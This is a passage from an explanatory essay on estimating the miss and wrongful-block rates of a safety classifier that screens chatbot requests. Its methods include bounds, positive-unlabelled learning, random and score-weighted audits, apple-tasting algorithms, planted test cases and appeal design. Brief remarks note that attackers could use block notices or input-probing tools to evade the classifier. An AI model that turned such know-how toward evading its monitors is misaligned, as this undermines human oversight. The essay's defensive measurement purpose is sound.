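Worst-case reasoning can also settle some decisions about the classifier. Suppose it blocked 100 requests of one kind, and reviewers have overturned 90 of those blocks. Letting all 100 through removes 90 wrongful blocks and adds at most 10 misses, so it reduces total errors whatever the correct labels for the other ten are. Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for algorithms that affect two groups. Under certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the observed data are sometimes enough to show that the current algorithm is not among the best available. In those cases, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

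### Limiting how different the unreviewed cases can be

A range from 8% to 97% is too wide for most purposes. To narrow it, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, have the analyst state how far unreviewed cases can differ from reviewed ones with the same recorded features. Let r be the error rate among reviewed blocks and u the share of blocks that are unreviewed. If unreviewed blocks are wrong at least L times and at most H times as often as reviewed ones, the overall error rate is between

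r × (1 − u + L·u) and r × (1 − u + H·u)

Setting both L and H to 1 assumes that labels are missing at random. In the running example r is 73% and u is 89%. If wrongly blocked people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly blocked ones, H is at most 1, which gives these ranges:

| Unreviewed blocks are wrong | Error rate among all blocks |
|---|---|
| At any rate | 8% to 97% |
| At most as often as reviewed ones | 8% to 73% |
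| Between a quarter as often and equally often | 24% to 73% |
| Between half as often and equally often | 40.4% to 73% |
| Between three-quarters as often and equally often | 57% to 73% |

The true ratio is 0.49 (36% of unreviewed blocks are wrong), so the range in the fourth row narrowly excludes the true error rate of 40%. The operator could not tell from the records that its limit was too strict.

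It is hard to choose a ratio of unappealed to appealed error rates, because the ratio differed widely between the two public programs that checked unappealed decisions. In Michigan, unappealed fraud findings were wrong about three-quarters as often as appealed ones. In Medicare Advantage, the ratio was only about one-seventh, as far as the reviewers' standards are comparable. An operator that used Michigan's ratio for a process like Medicare Advantage's would greatly overestimate its errors.

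Working backwards from a conclusion is often easier. Suppose a manager believes most blocks are wrong. That follows from the records unless unreviewed blocks are wrong less than 0.65 times as often as reviewed ones. The Medicare figures suggest a ratio that low is quite possible, so the manager shouldn't rely on the belief.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded about a third of them. A credit score's mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 0.143 for funded loans. If unfunded applicants would have defaulted between one and two times as often as similar funded ones, the error for all applicants is between 0.138 and 0.182, which is still a useful range. The AUC was less certain: it was 0.637 for funded loans, but between 0.575 and 0.705 for all applicants if unfunded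 ones would have defaulted up to 1.5 times as often.

The score also had a 24% larger error for applicants with below-median incomes. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Someone who knows the loan market can judge whether that is plausible.

The limit can also come from data, such as differences between decision-makers, as in lending and bail. Another source is a proxy, a related outcome that the analyst observes for everyone. Lenders can use defaults on other loans, and the operator in the running example could have a second model classify all the blocked requests. Suppose its labels match the reviewers' on 90% of the appealed blocks, and it labels 35% of the unreviewed blocks wrongful. If it is equally accurate on the unreviewed blocks, between 25% and 45% of them were wrong, and the overall error rate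 is between 30% and 48%. These ranges are much more informative, but the second model may be less accurate on requests that nobody has explained in an appeal.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from confirmed examples of one kind, called positives, and unlabelled cases that may be of either kind. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski, 2026) gives fraud as an example. Banks confirm some fraudulent transactions, and the rest include both honest payments and undiscovered fraud. For an operator that wants to learn which blocks were wrong, the positives are the 80 overturned blocks, and the unlabelled cases are the blocks that nobody appealed.

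The simplest methods assume that every positive has the same chance c of getting a label. Then

P(wrongful | features) = P(overturned | features) / c

In the running example c is 20%, and 8% divided by 20% gives the true error rate of 40%. An operator that doesn't know c may be able to estimate it from blocks that are certain to be wrong. Suppose a bug blocked 50 plainly harmless requests, and users appealed 10 of those blocks and won. That suggests c = 20%. With so few cases, c could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which puts the number of wrongful blocks between about 240 and 710. The estimate is also valid only if the users affected by the bug were as likely to appeal as everyone else who was wrongly blocked.

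Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, consider assumptions about such certain cases too strict. They let the chance of a label vary with recorded features and give each known positive a weight proportional to one over its estimated chance. Training then minimizes

loss = π·R⁺(known positives) + R⁻(all cases) − π·R⁻(known positives)

R⁺ is the model's average loss if the cases count as positive, and R⁻ is its average loss if they count as negative. The middle term treats every case as negative, which mislabels the hidden positives, and the last term subtracts the loss they would add. π is the share of all cases that are positive, which Wang and colleagues assume is known. For blocks, that share is the error rate, which the operator can't get from appeals.

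The method raised the accuracy of four existing techniques by 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points on images of handwritten digits and by 0.9 to 3.0 points on small photographs. On an Alzheimer's database the gains were only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues also warn that underestimating the chance that a case is labelled can cause a large bias. If the operator thinks group B's wrongly blocked members appeal 2% of the time instead of 5%, it will estimate from the group's ten overturned blocks that 500 blocks were wrongful, instead of 200. That is every block in the group. If it overestimates the appeal rate by the same amount, at 8%, its estimate will be 125.

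Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski tested several methods on 13 real datasets and one artificial one, where labelling depended on the cases' features. A method designed for completely random labelling gave stable results but didn't consistently beat simpler clustering methods. With 30% of positives labelled, adding artificial positive examples to the training data raised one clustering method's AUC by 7.7% when labelling was random and by 2.1% when it depended on features. The running example has a lower labelling rate than any they tested.

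Some methods treat selected unlabelled cases as negatives. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) examines one that selects cases from a chosen range of the model's own ranking. On most datasets, the selected cases contained more hidden positives than a random selection would have. The worse the selection, the further the method tended to fall short of one trained with the true labels (rank correlation 0.71). An operator that labels unappealed blocks as correct based on its classifier's ranking risks the same mistake.

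### Pseudo-labels for unreviewed cases

A pseudo-label is a model's guess that engineers use as the label for an unreviewed case. The lender's extrapolation from accepted to refused applicants was an early version. In the running example, a model that has learned only the overall result of the 110 rulings would mark 73% of the 890 unreviewed blocks, or 647, as wrongful, although only 320 are.

Chang and Wiens developed a more careful method for medical data in which untested patients count as healthy:

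1. Train one model to predict illness from the tested patients, and another to predict each patient's chance t of being tested.
2. Set a target Q for each patient. For tested patients it is the test result, and for untested ones it is the first model's current prediction.
3. Retrain the first model to minimize loss(Q, ŷ) + Q × loss(ỹ, ŷ·t), where ŷ is its new prediction and ỹ is the recorded label, which is "healthy" for anyone untested.
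4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

The second part of the loss lowers the predicted risk of untested patients, most strongly for those whom doctors would usually have tested. The reasoning is that if such a patient were ill, a test would probably have shown it.

In a simulation in which doctors tested a quarter of patients, the pseudo-label method had a median AUC of 0.787. Treating untested patients as healthy gave 0.657, but training only on tested patients did better than either, at 0.815. The pseudo-label method was more reliable, however. When Chang and Wiens varied how illness depended on patients' characteristics, its worst AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested patients. It also had a smaller gap in performance between groups, although no method reduced that gap much when doctors tested very few patients.

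The researchers then hid test results in the records of 5,301 hospital patients and tried to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the true labels, and it did better than training on tested patients alone.

The method assumes that testing depends only on recorded characteristics, including the patient's group. This is at least a reasonable approximation for medical tests, because doctors order them before knowing the results, but it fits appeals much less well.

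Pseudo-labels can also make fairness measurements misleading. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that comparing groups only on accepted cases can mismeasure disparity, and uses a model to fill in the missing labels. In the two-group example, a model that filled in the unreviewed blocks at each group's overturn rate would repeat the false disparity (82% against 40%) in a dataset that looks complete.

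### Why none of these methods finds the misses

An operator with the right outside information can extend what reviewers found in appealed blocks to blocks that nobody appealed, but not to requests that passed, because those requests never get labels from appeals. Even Rambachan and colleagues' method assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

A prediction model can still estimate the number of misses among passed requests, but the data can't correct the estimate. In the running example, reviewers upheld 27% of the appealed blocks. A model that applied this rate to the 99,000 passed requests would estimate about 27,000 misses, but there are actually 1,400. The worst-case bounds on the number of misses are zero and 99,000. Since only 30 blocks are known to be correct, the classifier's catch rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 100%.

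Positive-unlabelled learning doesn't help if the operator switches the categories and treats the 30 upheld blocks as known examples of harm. The method might find passed requests that resemble those 30, but the classifier has already blocked the requests it scored as most harmful. The 30 examples include no harmful requests of the kinds that the classifier always passes.

Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) prove in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* that a learner can combine several biased samples and do nearly as well as with unbiased data, even if the bias depends on the true answer. But the learner must know how each sample is biased, and the samples must together cover every kind of case. Appeals alone don't meet the second condition because they cover only blocks.

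Adding reports extends coverage to misses that somebody notices and objects to. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed reports set an upper limit on the catch rate, provided the count of blocks includes every route by which the platform removes harmful content. In the social media version of the running example, reviewers overturned 80 of the 1,000 blocks, so at most 920 can be correct, and people reported 140 misses. The catch rate is therefore at most 920/(920 + 140), or 87%, while the true figure is 30%. If half of the misses are in closed groups whose members report nothing, the limit would fall only to 57% even if people reported every miss outside those groups.

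## Corrections that collect new labels

An operator has to label some misses and unappealed blocks to learn about them. Unlike a court or a lender, it can usually do so without changing the decision. A reviewer can judge a blocked request without lifting the block, and can judge a passed request after the chatbot has answered it.

Reviewers can't always tell whether a decision was correct by reading the request. If a novelist and a would-be poisoner send the same words, a reviewer who sees only the log can't tell them apart. Some harm appears only later, as when an agent's code change works for months and then fails. Privacy can also rule out a review, since Anthropic may have nothing to read when a business uses Fable 5.1 without data retention. If reviewers can't decide 10% of the cases they look at, they can only estimate the error rate as a range at least 10 percentage points wide, however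 many cases they read.

### Random audits of blocks

Suppose the operator in the running example draws 300 of its 1,000 blocks at random and reviewers read them all. On average they find 120 wrongful blocks, and the estimated error rate has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 300) = 5.5 percentage points

About 95% of such audits would therefore estimate an error rate between 34.5% and 45.5%, whereas the appeal records alone were consistent with any rate from 8% to 97%. The margin of error depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the number of blocks, so 300 reviews would work about as well for a classifier that had blocked a million requests. The Medicare Advantage audit used 247 denials to represent 12,273.

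An audit also lets the operator estimate the appeal rates that the methods in the last section needed but couldn't supply. Reviewers have already ruled on the 110 appealed blocks, so the operator can draw its sample of 300 from the other 890. About 108 of the 300 (36%) will be wrong, which implies 320 wrongful blocks that nobody appealed. Adding the 80 that were overturned on appeal gives 400 wrongful blocks, so wrongly blocked people appeal 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 5% for rightly blocked people. Because of sampling error, the 20% could be anywhere from about 18% to 23%. The operator can use these rates to turn later appeal counts into error rates until a new appeal form or a new kind of user changes who appeals.

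If the operator splits the audit evenly between groups A and B from the property-tax section, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for each group. That is precise enough to show that the two groups have similar error rates, even though their overturn rates were 82% and 40%.

### Looking for misses

The same audit works badly on passed requests, because only 1.4% of them are harmful. In a random sample of 300, reviewers will find about four harmful requests that the classifier missed. With so few, the operator can conclude only that the classifier missed between roughly 360 and 3,400 in all, and that it catches between 15% and 62% of harmful requests. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, reviewers would have to read more than 6,000 passed requests.

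Reviewer error also distorts an audit of passed requests far more than an audit of blocks. If reviewers misjudge one case in ten, an audit of blocks gives an error rate of 42% instead of 40%. In an audit of 300 passed requests, the same reviewers would flag about 33, but only 4 of those would be real misses. An operator that knows the reviewers' error rates exactly can correct for this. But if it assumes they wrongly flag 9% of harmless requests when the true figure is 10%, its corrected estimate will be nearly double the true rate. It is safer to have other people check everything the first reviewers flag.

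The classifier's own scores can make the search more efficient. Suppose the 4,000 passed requests with the highest harm scores include 1,200 of the misses, and the other 95,000 include 200. The operator reviews 150 from each group and estimates the number of misses as

Σ y_i / p_i

where y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the request's chance of review. This is the inverse-probability weighting of the last section, except that the operator has set p itself and doesn't have to guess it. Each high-scoring request counts as about 27, and each of the others as about 633.

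| | 300 at random | 150 high-scoring, 150 others |
|---|---|---|
| Misses found, on average | 4 | 45 |
| Typical error in the estimated number of misses | 675 | 385 |

The gain is larger for training than for measurement. Reviewers find eleven times as many examples of harm, but the typical error in the estimate falls by less than half. Nearly three-quarters of such audits would find no misses in the low-scoring group, and each miss found there adds 633 to the estimate.

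Large platforms already combine model scores with random sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that Meta has released open-source software for this. The paper also covers labelling by language models, which makes large samples practical. People would need 8,250 hours to read all 99,000 passed requests at five minutes per request. But a language model's behavior can drift when its developer updates it or when policies change, so the paper recommends regular checks against human judgments.

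An operator that reviews only the highest-scoring requests can fail to learn how much each characteristic of a request contributes to its risk. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) shows this in a simulation of insurance, where investigating the most suspicious claims is common. Each claim had two characteristics, and the insurer had to learn how strongly each predicted fraud. The insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, which was always one with both characteristics at their maximum. From such claims it could learn only the sum of the two weights, and after 1,000 investigations it still had the individual weights wrong. When it instead picked claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk, it learned both. The researchers have not proved that this always works.

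### Random audits of taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept its random audits separate from its targeted ones. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, which examiners check almost line by line. The agency uses this sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train its main risk model. It doesn't train that model on its targeted audits, which are equivalent to labels from suspicious cases alone.

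Random audits are unpopular because they burden people who have paid correctly, and tax agencies have faced pressure to reduce them. Henderson and colleagues therefore looked for a way to collect revenue and measure underpayment with the same audits. Their method groups returns by predicted underpayment, picks a group at random with higher average risk making a group more likely to be chosen, and then picks a return at random within that group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so weighting the results accordingly gives an unbiased estimate of underpayment.

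They tested this on random audits from 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave badly biased estimates for the whole population. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced that bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it. The new method removed it and raised comparable revenue, but its estimates were noisier.

Reading a logged request takes none of the user's time, so random audits should be easier to justify for an oversight model than for a tax agency. But they do reduce users' privacy. In the running example, if a reviewer reads passed requests from 300 people, about 296 of those people have done nothing wrong.

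### Apple tasting

The apple-tasting problem from the first section is one way to decide how often an operator should check requests that look harmless. In this setting, a prediction of "harmful" sends the request to a reviewer, and it is a mistake either to send a harmless request to review or to pass a harmful one.

Helmbold and co-authors proposed an algorithm in 2000 that sometimes checks an item it would otherwise leave alone. As Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, state the rule, the chance of such a check is

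√((m + 1) / t)

where t is the number of items checked so far and m is the number of mistakes found. With no mistakes in 100 checks, the learner checks 10% of the items that look harmless. After 10,000 checks this falls to 1%, but three mistakes along the way would raise it to 2%. Brantley and colleagues used the rule to decide when to ask a (simulated) human expert instead of trusting a cheap automatic labeller, and needed far fewer expert labels for similar accuracy. An operator with language-model reviewers and a few human ones has much the same problem.

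Theorists judge such algorithms by regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, cite a guarantee from the original work. Take a learner that would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses if it saw every label. With apple-tasting feedback over T rounds, a randomized version makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

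mistakes. If M₊ is 10 and M₋ is 4, that is 410 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, or 4.1%, and 4,010 in a million, or 0.4%. The learner goes on making mistakes, but they become steadily rarer.

Raman and colleagues prove that if some rule fits all the labels, the number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit, grows with the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case the learner never really improves. One-sided feedback matters, for example, when exactly one word on an endless list marks a request as harmful. A learner that sees every label errs once and then knows the word. With apple-tasting feedback, the learner has to send harmless requests to review to find the word, and its mistakes grow with the square root of the number of rounds. If instead every word but one marks a request as harmful, the learner can send everything to review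 and errs only once.

An operator with a backlog of logged requests can also choose which to review first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* proves that this choice adds a fourth pattern, in which mistakes grow at most logarithmically. For the single harmful word, mistakes still grow at roughly the square-root rate.

The checks don't have to be random. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, give a learner that uses no randomness and does almost as well as a randomized one when some rule fits every label, but much worse when none does. If the best rule errs 100 times in 10,000 rounds, their formulas give roughly 200 mistakes for a randomized learner and 1,100 for a deterministic one, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. An opponent can predict exactly what a deterministic learner will check.

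These guarantees, unlike those of most statistical methods, hold even if an opponent chooses the requests. But they compare the learner with a fixed rule, and users who keep inventing new disguises change which rule is best. Most of the guarantees also treat a wasted review and a miss as equally bad. *Apple Tasting Revisited* allows a miss to count as worse. Its learner uses Thompson sampling, meaning that it draws one plausible set of weights from its current probability distribution and acts as if they were correct. Its predictions for unfamiliar items vary more between draws, so it sometimes checks them, and does so less often as it learns.

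### When only a different decision gives a label

Rereading a refused application won't reveal whether the applicant would have repaid, so a lender has to explore by making some loans that its model would refuse. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies how long this is worthwhile in the simple case where all applicants look alike. If the lender values money now more than money later, it should be lenient at first, raise its standard as results come in, and stop lending for good if the results are poor enough. An unlucky start can therefore permanently shut out a group that would have been profitable. If only the long-run average matters, the lender should never stop completely.

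Most lenders couldn't afford unlimited exploration. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, cap the share of acceptances that turn out badly. Suppose the cap is 15% and the lender accepts 850 familiar applicants, of whom at most 10% will default. It can then accept

850 × (0.15 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.15) = 50

unfamiliar ones. Even if all 50 default, there are 135 defaults among 900 loans, which is exactly 15%.

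They tested the method on records of 251,000 Californians, using income as a stand-in for creditworthiness. With fairness constraints, it earned about 74,100 per round. A model that learned only from people it had accepted earned 71,100, a difference well within the variation between runs, and an ideal model with every label earned 75,700. The benefit to fairness was clearer. The gap between Black and white applicants in the share of qualified people accepted was 6 percentage points instead of 11. One earlier exploration method had no cap, and it lost money because 35% of its acceptances were bad.

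Corbin and colleagues simulated an alert that advises doctors against ordering a blood test when a model can confidently predict the result. If doctors follow the advice, the easy cases have no recorded results, so the model is evaluated on the hard ones. Its measured AUC was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to scrap a tool that worked. Their remedy is to withhold a random 5% of alerts and count each resulting test 20 times. In the simulation, this recovered the true performance, though withholding fewer alerts made the estimate noisier.

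### Is it acceptable to take risks in order to learn?

In most of the cases here, the operator can explore without releasing anything, which matters when a wrong guess could help someone make a weapon. Blocked requests stay blocked during an audit, and auditing requests that already passed releases nothing new. If the harm depends on what the chatbot would have answered, the operator can generate the answer and show it only to the reviewer.

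A more cautious operator can hold doubtful requests until someone has read them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025) study a hospital that must either test each arriving patient or predict whether they are ill. Their algorithm tests the patients whose predictions are least certain, and with high probability it keeps the share of wrong decisions below a chosen limit throughout, including while it is still learning. It needs more tests than a hospital that knew the true risks from the start, but the number of extra tests grows only with the square root of the number of patients, so a hundred times as many patients need about ten times as many extra tests.

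This guarantee assumes that patients keep coming from the same population, an assumption that fails when people try to evade a classifier. The limit also applies to all errors combined. In the running example, a classifier that blocked nothing would be wrong about only 2% of requests, so an operator would need a far lower limit or a separate one for misses. Holding requests makes users wait.

Planted test cases avoid the shortage of known misses. The operator writes harmful requests, sends them through the live system and discards the answers. If the classifier blocks 90 of 300, its catch rate on requests like these is 30%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A random sample of 300 passed requests would give a much less precise estimate. Planted cases can also expose failures that every detector shares, as Anthropic's planted commands did. But they cover only harms that someone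 has imagined, and the catch rate on real requests may be quite different. They also take expert time to write, and stop being a useful test once they leak into the training data.

Operators can also mix a few hundred cases with known answers into the requests that human reviewers read. This would let operators estimate how often reviewers err, an estimate that the audit of passed requests badly needed.

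Real exploration is easiest to defend where the worst outcome is mild. Corbin and colleagues' withheld alert leads at most to a blood test that the doctor had already ordered. An operator could likewise let through a random 5% of borderline spam to see whether recipients object. Keswani and colleagues' cap limits the number of wrong acceptances but not how much harm each one can do, so it would not be enough for weapons questions.

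### Changing the appeal process

Better appeals processes can produce more labels as well as fairer treatment. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways that contesting an automated decision can fail: people get no reason for the decision, they get a reason but no evidence to test it with, they have nowhere to appeal, the reviewers have no clear standards, or winning changes nothing. Each failure can leave the operator with a missing or false label.

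Stewart surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among those that had ended, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 disputes, while people without such evidence won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court, so it doesn't show that access to evidence wins cases. As a remedy, Stewart proposes letting people change their inputs and see whether the decision changes. A blocked user could find out that removing one word would have avoided the block, and say so in an appeal. The same tool would be very useful to an attacker, and Stewart suggests that only licensed representatives should have access to it in high-risk areas.

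The easiest change is to tell people about every block. People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, as happened with Michigan's undelivered notices and Fable 5's hidden safeguard. In the two-group example, if group B could find the appeal button as easily as group A and appealed its wrongful blocks at the same 35% rate, its overturned blocks would rise from 10 to 70. The drawback, as with Fable 5, is that attackers get the notices too.

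Making appeals easier brings in more labels but not necessarily a fairer sample, as the Dallas County chatbot showed. Making them harder, as the Reddit form did, mostly removes unsuccessful appeals. An operator that wants representative labels should probably avoid such a form, even if it saves reviewers' time.

Automatic review removes the need to appeal. At five minutes a request, reviewers could read all 1,000 blocked requests in about 83 hours, compared with about 9 hours for the 110 appeals. If they never erred, they would find all 400 wrongful blocks, but they would not find requests that the model wrongly allowed, because they would read only blocked ones. Michigan's review of its unappealed fraud findings is the best evidence that reviewing unappealed decisions can matter. If reviewing every block would take too much time, an operator could reserve automatic review for groups that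 rarely appeal or for blocks that do serious damage.

Operators can also ask a random sample of users about a decision. Suppose the operator contacts 300 blocked users, 180 reply, and reviewers who read the replies find that 81 of the blocks were wrong. The blocks of the 120 users who didn't reply could all have been right or all wrong, so between 27% and 67% of the 300 blocks were wrong. This is much less precise than having reviewers read all 300 requests, but users can explain what they wanted, which the log may not show. Some will lie, so a reviewer has to judge each explanation.

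The method suits chatbot ratings particularly well because the user's opinion is the label. It would correct the earlier flattery example if both kinds of user were about equally willing to answer. But each question interrupts someone, and people who see too many may start clicking without reading, as the testers seemed to do with permission prompts.
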